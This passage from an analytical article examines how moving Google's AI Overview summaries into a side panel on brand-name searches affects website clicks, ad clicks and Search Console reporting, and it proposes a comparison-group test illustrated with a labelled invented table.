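None of these studies measured attention to a summary in the right-hand column, so the largest gap in the evidence is how many people read it. Someone who types "zillow" to look at houses may never glance to the right, but Apple's panel has product pictures, a star rating and a button, which are harder to overlook than a paragraph of text. A knowledge panel used to occupy the same space, so the useful comparison is with that panel rather than with an empty column. Google could help by publishing how often people press "Show more".

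### Why company names may be different

A summary can tell someone when Coca-Cola was invented, but someone who wants to log in to a bank still has to go to the bank's site.

The June version of the experiment somewhat supports this distinction. According to PPC Land, informational searches made up 71 percent of the sample, and hiding the summaries added 0.26 clicks per informational search that would have shown one. Navigational searches made up 18 percent, and the effect on them wasn't distinguishable from zero. That estimate is too noisy to rule out a real effect in either direction.

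It also includes few searches like the ones that now bring up the panel, because the experiment ended in February 2026, when Google rarely showed an AI Overview for a large company's name alone. The navigational searches that did trigger one were probably unusual, and many may have been longer phrases.

Pew's data shows how easily brand names can distort a comparison. In the statistical model that Chapekis and colleagues used, the odds of a click on a one-word search are about half as high when there is an AI Overview. In March 2025, one-word searches with a summary were probably mostly terms that people wanted explained, while those without one included nearly all the famous brand names, which people search for in order to click. The model controls for a search's length and grammar but not for whether the person wanted a particular site, so its result shouldn't be read as the effect of an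 AI Overview on searches for names such as "amazon".

By contrast, Digital Applied (2026) reports that click-through rates on branded queries are about 18 percent higher when an AI Overview appears. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 50 percent would become 59. It's weak evidence that the summaries help brands, because Google may have shown the summaries more often for well-known companies that already got more clicks. The figure also dates from May 2026, before the summaries became common on searches for a brand name alone, so it must mostly describe longer phrases such as "zillow rent estimate".

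### What a company could gain or lose

Companies whose summary used to appear above their own link, as Adobe's did in September, have the most to gain. If the summary has moved, their own result is now the first thing below any ads. For companies whose link was already first, the main change is that other results have moved up.

The panel can also send people to the company's website. Apple's panel has a button to www.apple.com, and a person who would once have clicked on the main result may now press that instead, so a fair count has to include clicks on both. Links to sources in the text probably matter much less, since Agarwal and Sen found that citations in AI Overviews produced only about 8 percent of all clicks.

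Brands may lose visits from people who find what they need on the results page. Apple's panel gives a customer service number, the founders' names and the time allowed for free returns, so someone who wanted only one of these no longer needs to visit Apple's site. But knowledge panels already listed founders and other basic facts, so any new loss is more likely to come from the shop details and the generated text.

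Not every lost visit costs the company money. A shop loses little if a customer finds its phone number on Google and calls, while a website that earns money from advertising loses revenue each time. Google has argued that the clicks remaining after an AI Overview are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no such difference in bounce rates or time spent on the sites people visited, so the missing visitors were not necessarily just passing through. The biggest loss would be a customer who was ready to buy, read a "Reputation" section and went elsewhere. In a click count, that customer looks the same as one who only wanted a phone number.

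### Ads on a company's own name

Companies often buy ads on searches for their own names, partly to keep a competitor's ad from being the first thing people see. The evidence on how AI Overviews affect ads is mixed, and none of the figures below separates out searches for the advertiser's own name.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive has published two quite different results. Its November 2025 study of 3,119 informational queries, as reported by PPC Land, found that the click-through rate of ads on searches with an AI Overview had fallen from 19.7 to 6.34 percent since June 2024. The agency's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 53 client companies and a wider range of searches. It found that the click-through rate of ads rose slightly on searches with an AI Overview, from 14.6 percent in January 2025 to 16.2 percent in February 2026, and fell from 26 to 21.8 percent on searches without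 one.

The difference probably comes more from the choice of searches than from a sudden recovery. Seer also labelled each search by whether it had an AI Overview in the most recent check and applied that label to every earlier month, so some searches are in the wrong group for part of the period.

In the randomised experiment, people clicked on ads about 0.02 times per search whether or not they could see the summary. Agarwal and Sen caution that they measured ad clicks less precisely than organic clicks and could have missed a small effect.

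Ads also complicate measuring the effect of the move. Suppose a summary used to separate a company's ad from its free link. With the summary gone, some people who would have clicked the ad may choose the free link just below it. Organic clicks would rise and ad clicks would fall, with no change in the number of visitors. The company would save money on ads, but a report that covered only organic clicks would make the change look like new traffic. To find out how many people would reach the site without the ads, the company could pause ads on its own name in randomly chosen regions for a few weeks.

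### What Search Console reports

Search Console is the main source of click data for a company's own site, but many guides to it are out of date. According to Ahrefs' *How to Track AI Overviews* (2026), last updated in May, Google gave site owners no way to identify impressions (appearances of a link on a results page) or clicks from AI Overviews.

A few days later, on 3 June, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a separate report, which at first showed impressions but no clicks. Google then gradually gave more site owners access. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* says that all of the roughly 25 accounts its writer checked had the report.

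Taylor (2026), in *Google’s 'Generative AI' Search Console Data Is A Trap For Marketers*, warned in July that Google counts every link in an AI Overview as position one. An "About" page that ranks twentieth for the company's name can therefore seem to jump to the top when a summary cites it, even if nobody clicks.

Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, reported that on 1 December Google began to show clicks and click-through rates from AI Overviews and AI Mode. For privacy reasons, Google groups the searches by topic instead of listing them individually, so Zillow can't use the data to see how many people clicked after searching for "zillow" alone.

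Google announced at the same time that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked several sites and found that the rate in AI features was usually lower, though he notes that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web. He also points out that the report can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. A person who reads the panel and closes the page produces no click for Google to report.

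The ordinary performance report, whose totals include the AI features, is more useful for studying the move. It also lists individual searches, as Google's *Performance report (Search results)* explains, so a company can look up its exact name and limit the results to desktop computers in the United States. A company's site appears for almost every search for its name, so the number of impressions roughly equals the number of searches.

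Measuring searches for a company's exact name is safer than using Search Console's filter for branded queries, which includes longer phrases. Companies also need their own dated screenshots, because the performance report doesn't show which column an AI Overview was in.

### A test with a comparison group

Comparing a company's clicks in October and November doesn't show what would have happened if Google had left the layout alone. A group of similar companies whose search results kept the old layout can provide an estimate. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this kind of design for Wikipedia, comparing traffic to English articles with traffic to the corresponding articles in other languages, which AI Overviews presumably hadn't affected.

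For the brand layout, one group would be retailers whose summaries moved to the right in late October, and the other would be retailers whose summaries stayed in the main column through November. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | 5–25 October | 9–29 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout: searches for the name | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | +50% |
| New layout: clicks on the company's links | 600,000 | 960,000 | +60% |
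| New layout: click-through rate | 60% | 64% | +4 points |
| Old layout: searches for the name | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | +50% |
| Old layout: clicks on the company's links | 464,000 | 756,000 | +63% |
| Old layout: click-through rate | 58% | 63% | +5 points |

The estimated effect of the new layout is the difference between the two changes:

(64 − 60) − (63 − 58) = −1 percentage point

Without the move, the first group's rate would presumably have risen by five points as well, to 65 percent. That would have meant 975,000 clicks in November instead of 960,000, so in this example the new layout reduced the companies' clicks by about 15,000.

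A retailer in the first group that looked only at its own figures would have reached the opposite conclusion, because its clicks rose by 60 percent and its click-through rate also rose. The shopping season caused both increases. Black Friday was on 27 November, and people who search for a shop's name around that time are more likely to want to buy something there. Almost any change Google made at the end of October would therefore have seemed to help retailers.

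The comparison group corrects for the season only if the season affects both groups in the same way. If the second group had been software companies whose rate stayed at 58 percent all autumn, the same calculation would have given a gain of four points. A researcher can check this by running the calculation on the same weeks of 2025, when neither group had the new layout. The result should be close to zero if the groups match.

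A good comparison group also helps account for Google's other changes. The core update and the new Gemini model, which both arrived in mid-November, distort the result only if they affected one group more than the other.

It would be a mistake to treat the millions of searches as millions of independent pieces of evidence. One company's advertising campaign or bad press can change all of its figures at once, so the number of companies matters most. Suppose that the change in click-through rate typically varies by about five points from company to company (the standard deviation). With *n* companies in each group, the 95 percent margin of error is

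1.96 × √(5² / *n* + 5² / *n*)

With 40 companies in each group, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, too wide to distinguish a one-point loss from no effect. Reducing it to one point would take about 190 companies in each group.

The results should also show clicks and searches separately, because a click-through rate can fall without any loss of visitors. In October 2025, Seer Interactive recorded a rise in impressions for pages cited in AI Overviews from 15.8 million to 33.1 million in a month. Clicks stayed at about 400,000, so the rate fell by about half.

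The hardest part of a test now would be finding companies for the comparison group. The summaries became common on searches for large brands' names only at the end of September, and by December Schwartz was almost always seeing them on the right. A test would therefore depend on data collected in October and November. It would also have to separate companies whose summary was above their own link from those whose summary was below it, since only the first group could regain the top position. Tracking firms may have records of the layouts, but they would need the companies' permission to use their click data.

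A new randomised experiment would measure the effect of position directly, in any season and without relying on old records. Researchers could adapt the browser extension from Agarwal and Sen's study to leave the panel on the right for some people, put the same text in the main column for others and hide it for a third group. The original experiment recorded about 12,000 navigational searches in its two main groups over two weeks, so a somewhat larger one might include enough searches for company names.

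Google could run the same test much more easily by keeping the old layout for a random share of its users. It may well have done so before the move.
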